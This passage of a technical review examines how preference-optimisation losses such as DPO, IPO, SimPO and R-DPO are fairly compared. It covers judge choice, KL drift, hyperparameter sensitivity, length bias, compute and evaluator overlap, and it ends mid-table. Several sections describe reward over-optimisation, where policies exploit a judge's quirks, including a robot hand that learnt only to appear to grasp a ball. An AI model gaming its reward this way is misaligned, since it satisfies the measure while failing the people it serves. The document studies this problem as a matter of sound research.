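Sun and colleagues first used the set-up to examine whether it helps to train on prompts like those in the test. They trained one 8B model on lmsys prompts and another on synthetic prompts from a pipeline similar to those behind two public datasets, UltraChat and Daring-Anteater. The same SFT model generated the answers for both. The loss was evidently DPO, since the lmsys model's test scores exactly match those of the 8B DPO model in the main experiments.

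The judge's average reward and the win rate rose clearly during training. MT-Bench scores, graded by Mistral Large 2, fluctuated too much to reveal much about either arm. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that popular benchmarks can hide the effect of a training method.

Noise is a plausible explanation, because MT-Bench has only 80 questions, compared with 1,024 validation prompts. But Mistral Large 2 is also a different grader, and training may have raised the judge's reward without raising Mistral's grades much. In that case, scores on a larger MT-Bench would have stayed flat too. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but having Mistral Large 2 grade the answers to the 1,024 validation prompts would.

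| Training prompts | Reward, lmsys test | Reward, AlpacaEval | Win rate, lmsys test | Win rate, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 5.284 | 5.383 | 50% | 50% |
| lmsys | 5.503 ± 0.016 | 5.600 ± 0.006 | 70.5% ± 1.2 | 71.6% ± 2.0 |
| Synthetic | 5.487 ± 0.008 | 5.635 ± 0.015 | 67.3% ± 1.0 | 73.3% ± 1.1 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that training on in-distribution prompts gives higher rewards. This is true on the lmsys prompts, although the intervals for the test reward overlap. On AlpacaEval, training on the synthetic prompts gave slightly higher rewards. The gap of 0.035 is about twice the gap on the lmsys test, which favoured the in-distribution prompts. Neither arm trained on AlpacaEval prompts, so the result does not contradict the idea that matching the test distribution helps. It does show that the better source of training prompts depends on the test prompts, even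 with the same judge. Sun and colleagues do not state the size of the synthetic set, so the arms may differ in the amount of data as well as its source.

### Gold reward models and simulated annotators

The design goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied what happens when a policy optimises an imperfect reward model too hard. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements this required, so they used InstructGPT's 6B reward model in place of human labellers and called it the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised against them using PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores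 highest. The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the score from the learnt reward model kept rising.

In that experiment, the policy was always optimised against a learnt reward model instead of the gold reward itself. Sun and colleagues' main arms remove the learnt model, so its errors do not affect the comparison of losses.

Tang and colleagues had already used a known judge to compare losses. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge, relabelled a summarisation dataset with it, and trained 110-million-parameter policies with each loss. Because the judge compares two responses rather than scoring each one separately, they also needed a fixed opponent, and they used a policy trained online with the judge.

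None of these experiments checked whether people would rank the methods in the same order, but Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) did in *AlpacaFarm*. They built 13 simulated annotators from commercial language models with different prompts, and randomly flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate human inconsistency. They then ran methods twice from the same 7B SFT model, once with simulated labels and a simulated evaluation, and once with human labels and a human evaluation. The scores are win rates against Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

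| System | Simulated pipeline | Human pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 samples | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-n answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples (starting model) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME (fine-tuning on preferred answers) | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. That figure includes outside models such as GPT-4 and the untrained LLaMA 7B, which are easy to rank because they are so far apart. Without them, the correlation is 0.94, and the rankings disagree only on the order of the two SFT models. The four methods that use preferences are in the same order in both rankings, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

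This is encouraging evidence for broad rankings, but weak evidence about small differences between losses. Preference methods next to each other in the ranking were 4 to 8 points apart in the human evaluation, whereas offline losses often differ by only a point or two. Dubois and colleagues tested DPO only in simulation, where it tied with PPO at 46.8%. The human evaluators were also a selected group of 16 crowdworkers, chosen from 34 because they agreed with the researchers' judgements more than 70% of the time.

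### How far one judge can stand for others

Sun and colleagues are right that any reasonable reward model can serve as the judge if the question is which method best optimises that judge. But they used only one judge, so they did not test whether the methods would rank the same under another.

A high rank on RewardBench is weak evidence that a reward model judges as people do. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a 20B InternLM2 reward model scores 90.2 on RewardBench and the 7B version 87.6. On PPE Pref, which tests agreement with human choices, the 7B model scores higher, at 62.1 against 61.0. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tested reward models on six tasks and found that they often struggle to capture preferences across several dimensions. A judge may also have a simple bias, such as favouring long answers, and the method that exploits it best will then win.

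A subtler problem arises when the judge has more in common with one arm than with another. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32B gold judge on votes for Reddit stories and used it to label data for smaller judges. Some of the smaller judges gave a verdict immediately and others reasoned first, and the two kinds also had different training objectives. Each small judge then supplied the preferences for online DPO. The gold judge preferred the policies trained with the immediate-verdict judges in seven of eight matched settings.

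The gold judge also gives immediate verdicts and belongs to the same Qwen3 model family as the smaller judges. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that part of the advantage could come from shared preferences, but they did not test this. A second judge, a 235B Qwen3 model, compared outputs from two of the settings. It chose the immediate-verdict arm in 42 of 80 cases, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%. The sample is too small to rule out either a real advantage or no advantage. In one of those settings, 94% of the winning arm's best-rated outputs had the same opening line, and the gold judge still rated them highly.

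Sun and colleagues' judge is also related to the models it scores, because the SFT models learnt from a chat model in the judge's family. All the arms share this link, so it gives none of them an obvious advantage, but the judge's preferences may be easier for these models to satisfy than an unrelated judge's. Regrading the final outputs with a second, unrelated reward model would check for this without further training.

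### A judge that never contradicts itself

A reward model's preferences are also easier to learn than people's. In AlpacaFarm, a human annotator agreed with the majority of three others only 66% of the time. Sun and colleagues' judge always gives the same answer the same score, and the preferred response in each pair is the highest-scoring one sampled, so a loss that allows for wrong labels, such as cDPO, has no label errors to correct. Reward-aware losses also receive the exact gap between two scores, which human comparisons do not provide.

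Dubois and colleagues found that a judge that is too consistent can change the ranking of methods. They replaced their 13 noisy simulated annotators with a single GPT-4 prompt, which agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other but varied much less. With human labels or the noisy simulation, win rates eventually fell as training pushed the learnt reward higher. Win rates did not fall with the single prompt, and sampling the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human results. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels make the learnt reward model worse and so easier to over-optimise. Noise cannot be the only cause of over-optimisation, because Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall with perfectly consistent labels.

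An experimenter can add noise to the training labels and still measure success with the exact reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) did this with a 70B gold reward model and 300,000 comparisons in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They drew each label from the Bradley–Terry probability instead of always choosing the higher score, which changed 33.6% of the labels. This is probably more realistic than AlpacaFarm's random flips, because it mostly affects pairs with similar scores. The gold reward still grew with the amount of data in roughly the same way. However, they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so it is unclear whether a ranking of losses would stay the same under such noise.

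The amount of noise depends on the scale of the judge's scores. With raw Nemotron rewards, a gap of 0.2 would give the better answer only a 55% chance of winning. One option is to rescale the rewards until the noisy labels agree with each other about as often as human annotators do.

Even a perfect result on this test shows only that a method optimises the judge well. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up covers errors in learning the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want. Their example is a robot hand that learnt from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. AlpacaFarm provides direct evidence of the gap. PPO was the best training method both in simulation and with human labels, but when people evaluated the PPO model trained on simulated labels, it won 43% of comparisons, against 44% for the SFT model it started from. PPO trained on human labels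 won 55%.

### Reward against KL divergence

The reward at a single checkpoint depends on both the method and how far training has moved the policy. Raychev and colleagues trained policies with the same loss and several values of beta. The peak Elo rating from the gold judge, which is calculated from wins and losses, was 357 with a beta of 0.1 and 1,122 with a beta of 0.002. The corresponding KL divergences were 0.06 and 0.89, although smoothing makes these figures approximate. If the two runs had used different losses, a reader might have attributed the whole difference to the loss.

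The choice of checkpoint can even reverse which of two judges appears to produce the better policy. In another of their experiments, a policy trained with a specially trained reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 at step 460. A policy trained with the off-the-shelf version of that judge had a lower peak but scored 542 at the same step.

Plotting reward against KL divergence shows how much reward a method gains for a given amount of drift. The best possible curve has a simple form when the rewards of the SFT model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. Weighting the answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, as the optimal policy does, raises the mean by $s^2/\beta$ and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL divergence between the new policy and the old one is $s^2/(2\beta^2)$. Eliminating beta gives the gain in reward, $\Delta$:

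$$\Delta = s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

Aouad and colleagues prove that, in a model with independent, normally distributed rewards, no policy can exceed this gain. A gain of one standard deviation requires a KL divergence of at least 0.5 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), and a gain of two standard deviations requires at least 2 nats.

If arm P gains 1.2 standard deviations at a KL of 2, and arm Q gains 1.0 at a KL of 0.5, P has the higher reward. But Q has reached the maximum gain possible at its KL, while P has reached only 60% of the maximum at its KL, so further training or a smaller beta might take Q past P. To check, the experimenter would score several checkpoints of each arm, at several values of beta, and compare the curves where their KL ranges overlap. Each checkpoint's KL has to be computed from fresh answers sampled from that checkpoint, with the log-ratios summed over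 all tokens in each answer.

When the policy optimises a learnt reward model, the curve eventually bends down. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward as a function of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta' d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta' \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ are fitted constants, different for each method and unrelated to the beta in the loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta')$. Gao and colleagues fitted the form of this curve with up to 1,000 samples (a KL of about 6 nats) and confirmed its prediction with up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). Offline training can over-optimise too, because a finite dataset is also an imperfect stand-in for the judge. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found that performance rose and then fell as KL increased for both online and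 offline methods on four datasets, and compared the two kinds of method at equal KL.

Sun and colleagues plot reward and KL divergence separately against training steps for two online methods. Backward-KL RPO's reward rose faster than RLOO's and its KL rose more slowly, so plotting reward against KL would lead to the same conclusion. In their main results, they report only the reward and win rate at each arm's best checkpoint, so small differences there could come from unequal KL divergence.

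KL divergence has limits as a scale for comparing optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, and they advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised. A policy can drift in ways that don't affect reward, such as a change of wording, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour greatly. Equal KL therefore means equal distance from the reference policy, the quantity penalised in the KL-regularised objective, but not equal optimisation against the reward model. For arms with a learnt reward model, Gao and colleagues also plot the gold reward against the learnt one. PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike on that plot, although PPO reached a higher peak.

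## Differences in tuning, starting model and length that pass for differences in method

Comparing two arms at the same KL divergence removes one hidden difference between them, but others remain. One arm may have had more thorough hyperparameter tuning, a better starting model, longer answers, more training, or an evaluator whose preferences match those of its training judge. Any of these can produce a gap larger than the point or two that often separates offline losses, even when the judge is known.

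### Why identical settings are not equal treatment

As Tang and colleagues' analysis showed, the same beta holds different losses to the reference policy with different strength. It also affects how fast they train. Let $\Delta$ be the log-ratio gap between the preferred and rejected responses before multiplication by beta. The DPO loss is then $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, with the gradient

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

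Beta multiplies the DPO gradient, so a smaller beta slows training as well as loosening the tie to the reference policy. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that most DPO variants mix the two effects in the same way.

IPO is an exception. Its original squared loss sets a target of $\frac{1}{2\beta}$ for $\Delta$. At the first step, where $\Delta$ is zero, the gradient is $-1/\beta$ for IPO and $-\beta/2$ for DPO, so lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes IPO's first gradient ten times larger and DPO's ten times smaller. With plain gradient descent and a shared learning rate, IPO's first update goes from 200 times the size of DPO's to 20,000 times. Sun and colleagues use a version of the IPO loss multiplied by $\beta^2/2$, which makes its first gradient equal to DPO's. Two implementations of IPO can therefore need very different learning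 rates. Adam cancels most of these constant factors, though Kruzhilov still saw training stall at very small values of $\beta$ with AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

SimPO's beta is on yet another scale, because the loss divides the log-probability by length. For a 200-token answer, SimPO with a beta of 2 multiplies the total log-probability by 0.01, as DPO does with a beta of 0.01. The effect of SimPO's margin, gamma, also depends on beta, because the preferred response has to lead by $\gamma/\beta$ in average log-probability per token. With gamma at 1, raising beta from 2 to 2.5 lowers the required lead from 0.5 to 0.4. *ξ-DPO* (2026) analyses why beta and gamma are hard to choose and replaces them with a single setting, taken from the distribution of reward gaps.

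Even within DPO, beta is a poor guide to how far the policy will drift. Kruzhilov trained a 4B Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA preference dataset, using plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. The final KL divergence was 0.83 per token with a beta of 0.002 and only 0.54 with a beta of 0.01, as the usual reading of beta would predict. But at still smaller betas the policy hardly moved. Suppose that training on a pair effectively stops when the gradient falls below some threshold $\tau$. The log-ratio gap it reaches is then

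$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

If beta is below $2\tau$, the first gradient is already under the threshold and the policy never leaves its starting point. The gap is largest when beta is about $4.6\tau$ and shrinks beyond that. A $\tau$ of about 0.0006 fits these runs and puts the peak near a beta of 0.0028. Kruzhilov estimated $\tau$ from the same runs, so the peak's position doesn't independently test the prediction, but the measured curve does rise and fall roughly as predicted.

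Two runs can also have the same loss and very different policies, because the loss depends only on the product $\beta\Delta$. On UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov compared a run with a beta of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001 to one with a beta of 0.02 and half that learning rate. The validation losses were nearly identical, but the KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3 and the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates by about 14 percentage points. A similar pair on HelpSteer3 differed about tenfold in KL. Dividing the loss by beta and subtracting a constant makes such runs distinguishable and removes beta's effect on the first gradient, without changing the optimum. All these experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, so the differences may be larger or smaller with full fine-tuning.

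### How much DPO varies with its settings

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, measured how results vary with learning rate and beta across five Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 14B parameters. They fine-tuned each base model and then ran DPO on about 259,000 pairs from the Dolci-Instruct dataset. They trained every model with the same nine combinations of three learning rates and three betas, and some models with up to nine more. They scored the models on four chat benchmarks with an AI judge and seven tests with fixed scoring rules, such as school mathematics.

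At 4B, the best and worst DPO settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best model would win about 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model weaker than it had been before DPO. A researcher who tunes a new loss but copies DPO's settings from another paper could therefore report a large win over DPO even if the new loss is no better.

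In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern with Mistral 7B. A beta of 0.01 did relatively well on MT-Bench, while the other values did much worse, some scoring below the SFT model, even though the training curves and validation results had looked alike. Zephyr did well with a beta of 0.1 on the same base network, so the best beta probably depends on the rest of the training setup.

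Good settings don't transfer reliably between model sizes. Mahadik and colleagues ranked the nine shared settings by chat performance at each size. The rankings agreed within the 0.6B–1.7B group and within the 4B–14B group, but every correlation between the groups was negative. Tuning on a small model to save money could therefore lead to poor settings for a large one.

Changing the dataset caused even greater problems. The team repeated the nine settings on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, starting from the same SFT models. The table gives the settings with the best average over all eleven benchmarks. Regret is 0 for the best of the nine settings and 1 for the worst.

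| Model | Best on Dolci (learning rate, beta) | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret of Dolci's choice on UltraFeedback | Regret of UltraFeedback's choice on Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
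| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 8B and 14B, the best setting on each dataset was the worst on the other. This may be due to run length rather than the content of the preferences, because one pass took 2,031 steps on Dolci and 469 on UltraFeedback. For the best settings at both sizes, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps was nearly the same on Dolci (0.0020) and UltraFeedback (0.0019), so the shorter run may just have needed a higher learning rate. However, the best beta also changed, and all of these settings lie at the edge of the shared grid. Training on 60,000 random Dolci pairs would help to separate the effect of run length from that of preference content.

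Validation loss was a weak guide to the best settings. Choosing the setting with the lowest loss gave an average regret of 0.53, about halfway between the best and worst settings, and at 0.6B that setting was the worst for chat. Beta changes the scale of the loss, but this cannot fully explain the problem. When Mahadik and colleagues compared learning rates only within each beta, the correlation between low loss and high benchmark scores still ranged from −0.67 at 0.6B to 0.67 at 14B.

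The best setting also depends on the benchmark. At 4B, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ on the chat benchmarks and five times as high on the fixed tests. The chat benchmarks agreed with each other fairly well at every size, while the fixed tests hardly agreed at all, partly because they measure different abilities. Experimenters should therefore decide what counts as success before the search starts. Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting with only one random seed, so some of the differences may be noise. They also tested only DPO, so it is unclear whether other losses are as sensitive.

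### A fair search

A fair comparison tunes each loss with similar effort, over settings that suit it. *Pre-DPO* (2025) comes close to this, with suitable ranges and similar numbers of runs for each loss. It first searched seven betas from 0.005 to 1 for DPO, and twelve combinations of beta and gamma for SimPO, with betas of 2 and 2.5. It then tried the two best settings for each loss at four more learning rates, for a total of 15 runs for DPO and 20 for SimPO. However, the first stage used a single learning rate, so it could have eliminated a beta that needed a different one. Mahadik and colleagues recommend searching beta and learning rate together.

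*InCo-DPO* (2025), by contrast, searched over four learning rates for its new method but ran the on-policy baseline with settings recommended in the SimPO paper. Such a search favours the new method even if all four settings are equally good. If their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the four will score about 1 point too high on average. Running many variants at their default settings avoids this bias but favours methods whose defaults happen to suit the chosen model and data.

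Experimenters should select hyperparameter values using the judge's scores on validation prompts, or several chat benchmarks, and use new prompts for the final comparison. If the best value lies at the edge of a range, they should extend the range. On Dolci, the smallest beta that Mahadik and colleagues tried, 0.01, had the best overall average at every size, so the optimum may be lower.

Short runs can make a full search practical. After 600 of the 2,031 steps, the ranking of settings had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking. This supports dropping weak settings of the same loss early, but not comparing different losses at that point, because one loss may start more slowly.

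The report of an experiment should include the score of every setting in the sweep. Suppose loss P scores 60 at its best setting and 40 at its median one, while loss Q scores 59 and 57. P has the higher best score, but Q is the better choice for a developer who can try only a few settings, and a report of only the best scores would not show this.

### The starting model and the reference policy

The starting model can matter a lot. In Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, extra fine-tuning on safe responses raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points. Liao and colleagues use two common kinds of starting model, a base network that they fine-tune themselves with Zephyr's recipe (the "Base" setting) and the developer's released chat model (the "Instruct" setting). The released Llama 3 model has already had preference training, so a gain from there measures what a method adds to Meta's training. Single-stage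 methods such as ORPO and ASFT raise a similar problem, because a fair comparison with DPO may require giving them a separate SFT stage and a beta parameter.

The source of the SFT responses also matters. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) fine-tune on the response that most annotators chose in each pair, which raises the probability of the preferred responses before preference training begins. Sun and colleagues fine-tune on another chat model's answers and then sample the pairs from the SFT model. Either choice allows a fair comparison if every arm shares it, but the best loss under one may not be the best under the other.

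The reference policy affects the target for each pair. Liao and colleagues rewrite the DPO loss to show this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} - \gamma_{\text{ref}}\right), \qquad \gamma_{\text{ref}} = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Suppose beta is 0.1 and one reference policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −40, while another reverses these values. Then $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ is −1 for the first and +1 for the second, so the policy's own log-probability gap has to be 20 higher under the second to reach the same loss. *Pre-DPO*, which trains with a separate guiding reference model, generally needed a larger beta than ordinary DPO. An ablation of the reference policy therefore needs a new search for beta.

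Controlling for the starting model means using the same checkpoint in every arm, as both the starting model and the reference policy, and publishing the data and learning rate used to train it. Ferrara and colleagues do this for every method and seed on a given model and dataset. Repeating the main comparison from a second starting model tests whether the ranking of methods depends on the first.

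### Length

AI judges often prefer longer answers, so a method can score higher just by making the model write more. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of 13B models in which the win rate under GPT-4 correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens. Better models may also write more, so length may not have caused all of those wins.

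DPO tends to lengthen answers even when the training data show only a small preference for length. Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on two human preference datasets, one of dialogue and one of summaries. Preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for rejected ones in the dialogue data, and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. The DPO models' answers were on average about twice as long as the responses in the data, and well outside their usual range. Smaller betas gave longer answers, so two models trained with different betas may differ in length whatever loss functions they use.

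The theory of DPO helps explain how a small bias can grow. Ferrara and colleagues show that a bias of $c$ in the reward, measured in log-odds, multiplies the policy's odds of producing the favoured feature by $e^{c/\beta}$ at the optimum. With a beta of 0.1, a bias of 0.1 multiplies those odds by 2.7, even though it makes annotators choose the favoured response only 52.5% of the time when quality is equal.

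Ferrara and colleagues also measured the lengthening on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators. The table shows their results for an 8B Llama model, scored by a small Skywork reward model. R-DPO, BA-DPO and SamPO are versions of DPO designed to reduce length bias, while Group-DRO reweights the annotators.

| Method | Average tokens | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 310 | 4.85 |
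| R-DPO | 317 | 5.73 |
| BA-DPO (one shared bias parameter) | 344 | 6.10 |
| DPO | 378 | 6.52 |
| Group-DRO | 381 | 6.49 |
| SamPO | 383 | 6.70 |

The judge ranks the methods almost exactly in order of answer length, so we cannot tell from its scores alone whether DPO's answers are better than BA-DPO's or just longer. But length does not explain all of the differences in score, because R-DPO achieved about half of DPO's gain over the SFT model while adding only 8 tokens, compared with DPO's 68.

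*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) adjusts the win rate to control for response length. It uses a logistic regression to predict the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, then recalculates the win rate with the length difference set to zero. If the model's quality adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning and its extra length adds 0.6, the raw win rate is 69% and the adjusted one is 55%. According to Zhao and colleagues, the adjustment raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports both raw and adjusted win rates, so readers can see the effect of the adjustment.

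The adjustment does not remove every effect of length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), the adjusted win rate of a single Llama 3 8B model ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for. Some of that range may reflect real differences in quality, since very short answers can leave out useful information. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) applies a similar adjustment on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. On the hard prompts, a policy trained with length control scored 17.3 and a much wordier one scored 16.6. Their intervals overlapped, so the adjusted scores alone do not show which is better.

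Another control changes the training loss. R-DPO, which Park and colleagues introduced, subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward. With $g$ as the implicit gap, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(g + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

The added term is positive when the preferred response is longer, which reduces the pair's influence on training, and a shorter preferred response increases it. On the dialogue data, regularised runs with smaller betas matched the average length of runs with a beta of 0.5 and had win rates close to 20% higher. They also had higher KL divergence, so the comparison did not control for drift.

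The penalty can overcorrect. Ferrara and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 0.005, which removed 77% to 89% of DPO's lengthening. The implicit reward then predicted the annotators' choices less well when the answers differed in length than when they didn't, which suggests that the model now favoured short answers too much. At the published value of 0.02, answers from the 0.5B model collapsed to 138 tokens, and the share with Markdown formatting rose from 62% under DPO to 70%. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), by contrast, R-DPO and a penalty on the reward shortened answers only modestly over repeated rounds of DPO.

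BA-DPO estimates length bias from the data instead of using a fixed penalty. When one answer has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the loss includes an extra parameter for the annotators' preference for length, which leaves less of that preference for the policy to learn. This removed about half of DPO's lengthening. Ferrara and colleagues also prove that the total length bias cannot be determined from the votes, because annotators who like length for its own sake and annotators who find longer answers better produce the same votes. How much bias to remove is therefore partly a value judgement.

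An experimenter can avoid the need for a length penalty by keeping only pairs whose answers have similar lengths, or by balancing the set so that the longer answer wins half the time. BA-DPO's loss reduces to ordinary DPO on pairs of equal length, because the bias term disappears. However, matching discards data, and the remaining pairs may cover different kinds of prompt, so every arm should use the same matched set. The experimenter still has to measure the length of the trained models' answers, because it may differ between models even when the training data are balanced.

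### Compute and data seen

"The same amount of training" can mean the same number of passes over the data, gradient steps, generated tokens or hours of computation. Suppose two arms each make one pass over 60,000 prompts in batches of 128. Both sample four answers per prompt, but the offline arm samples them in advance and trains on two, while the online arm samples them during training and trains on all four.

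| Measure | Offline arm | Online arm |
|---|---|---|
| Passes over the prompts | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient steps | 469 | 469 |
| Answers generated for one run | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Answers used in the loss | 120,000 | 240,000 |
| Answers generated for a search with 15 runs | 240,000 | 3.6 million |

The arms are equal on the first three measures, but the online arm trains on twice as many answers. It must also generate new answers for every run in the search, whereas the offline arm can reuse its stored ones. The same number of search runs therefore requires very different numbers of generated tokens. If the answers also differ in length between the arms, generating the same number of them takes different amounts of compute.

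Methods can also be ranked at equal computing time. Liao and colleagues note that SimPO takes about 20% less training time than DPO because it needs no reference model. At that rate, SimPO could run 500 steps in the time DPO takes for 400. Time also depends on hardware and code quality, so the comparison is fair only when both methods use the same machines and well-optimised software.

The right measure of training length depends on the question. A test of two offline losses should hold the stored responses, their order and the number of steps fixed. A developer choosing a method for a fixed budget needs a comparison at equal computing time, including the time spent on tuning. When online and offline arms cannot match on everything, plotting reward against both steps and generated tokens shows whether the winner depends on the measure. Each planned run length also needs its own learning-rate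 schedule, because a long run stopped halfway has not yet reached its final learning rate, as a completed short run has.

Unequal compute matters less when the method that received more of it still performs worse. In a test with artificial biases, Ferrara and colleagues gave EM-DPO, a method for handling disagreement between annotators, five times as many training steps as any other method. It still removed less bias than BA-DPO, so extra training cannot explain BA-DPO's lead.

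### Overlap between the training judge and the evaluator

When the same judge supplies the training preferences and the final scores, a method can score higher by learning the judge's quirks. Zephyr, with GPT-4 in both roles, had this advantage over Llama2-Chat, which was trained on human preferences. Sun and colleagues accept this overlap as part of their design. It becomes a confound when an experimenter treats the scores as evidence of general quality, or when only some of the compared models were trained on that judge's preferences.

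The effect can be large. The AlpacaFarm PPO model that gained 10 points over its SFT model in simulation gained nothing with human evaluators.

Ferrara and colleagues tested artificial biases by adding a signature with a first name to each UltraFeedback response and simulating 60 annotators who, on average, favoured women's names. The 8B SFT model gave women's names a probability of 47%. DPO raised this to 97%, while BA-DPO kept it at 49%. With the signatures removed, a reward model scored the two methods' answers almost equally, at 1.43 for DPO and 1.41 for BA-DPO. An evaluator with the same bias as the annotators would have favoured DPO for its signatures alone.

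Researchers can remove signatures and formatting before scoring, but they can't remove length. A more general check is to have a second, unrelated judge grade the same outputs. Mahadik and colleagues used a Qwen model and a Gemma model as judges. The two judges' rankings of DPO settings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98 for models of 1.7B and above, but at −0.27 for the 0.6B model, perhaps because its answers were hard to tell apart. High agreement makes it unlikely that a bias specific to one judge decided the ranking, though both judges may share a bias. A small human evaluation of the top-ranked settings can test for a shared bias.

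| Confound | Symptom | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal tuning | The new method had a search and the baseline has copied settings, or a winning value lies at the edge of its range | Equal search budgets, ranges suited to each loss, selection on validation prompts, and publication of the whole sweep |
| Beta and learning rate acting together | Similar losses but very different KL divergence, or hardly any movement at a small beta | A joint search over both settings, with the KL divergence of each run |
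| Starting model | A method's lead shrinks or disappears from another checkpoint | The same SFT checkpoint in every arm, and a repeat from a second one |
| Reference policy | The best beta changes when the reference changes | The same reference in every arm, or a new search for beta when the reference is the subject |
| Length | Scores rise in step with average tokens | Raw and length-adjusted win rates, average lengths, and length-matched training pairs |
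| Compute and data seen | The winner changes when the horizontal axis changes from steps to tokens or hours | A measure chosen before the experiment, with results on at least one other |
| Evaluator overlap | The lead shrinks under another judge or after removal of a surface feature | A second, unrelated judge and a human check of the finalists |

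## Changing only the objective

To test an objective on its own, an experimenter trains several models from the same SFT checkpoint, on the same stored responses and judgements, and changes only the loss. The prompts, the reference policy, the number of responses per prompt, the optimiser, the number of steps and the evaluator stay the same. Beta and the learning rate can differ, because they need to be tuned separately for each loss.

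Some losses cannot fully meet these conditions. SimPO has no reference policy to hold fixed, KTO does not use the pairing between responses, and ORPO and ASFT include their own supervised training. The studies that come closest to a clean test are NVIDIA's, which has a known judge, and one by researchers at the company T-Tech, who rebuilt ORPO and ASFT so that they could share a pipeline with DPO.

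### Five losses on the same stored pairs

Sun and colleagues trained their offline models for one pass over the same prompts, in batches of 256, with two responses per prompt. The 70B figures have no intervals because they come from single runs.

| Loss | Win rate, lmsys test, 8B | Win rate, AlpacaEval, 8B | Reward, lmsys test, 8B | Win rate, lmsys test, 70B | Win rate, AlpacaEval, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
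| SimPO | 71.6% ± 1.1 | 72.0% ± 1.6 | 5.533 ± 0.006 | 79.6% | 77.0% |
| DPO | 70.5% ± 1.2 | 71.6% ± 2.0 | 5.503 ± 0.016 | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| RPO, backward KL | 69.1% ± 1.5 | 72.8% ± 0.8 | 5.496 ± 0.014 | 78.7% | 80.9% |
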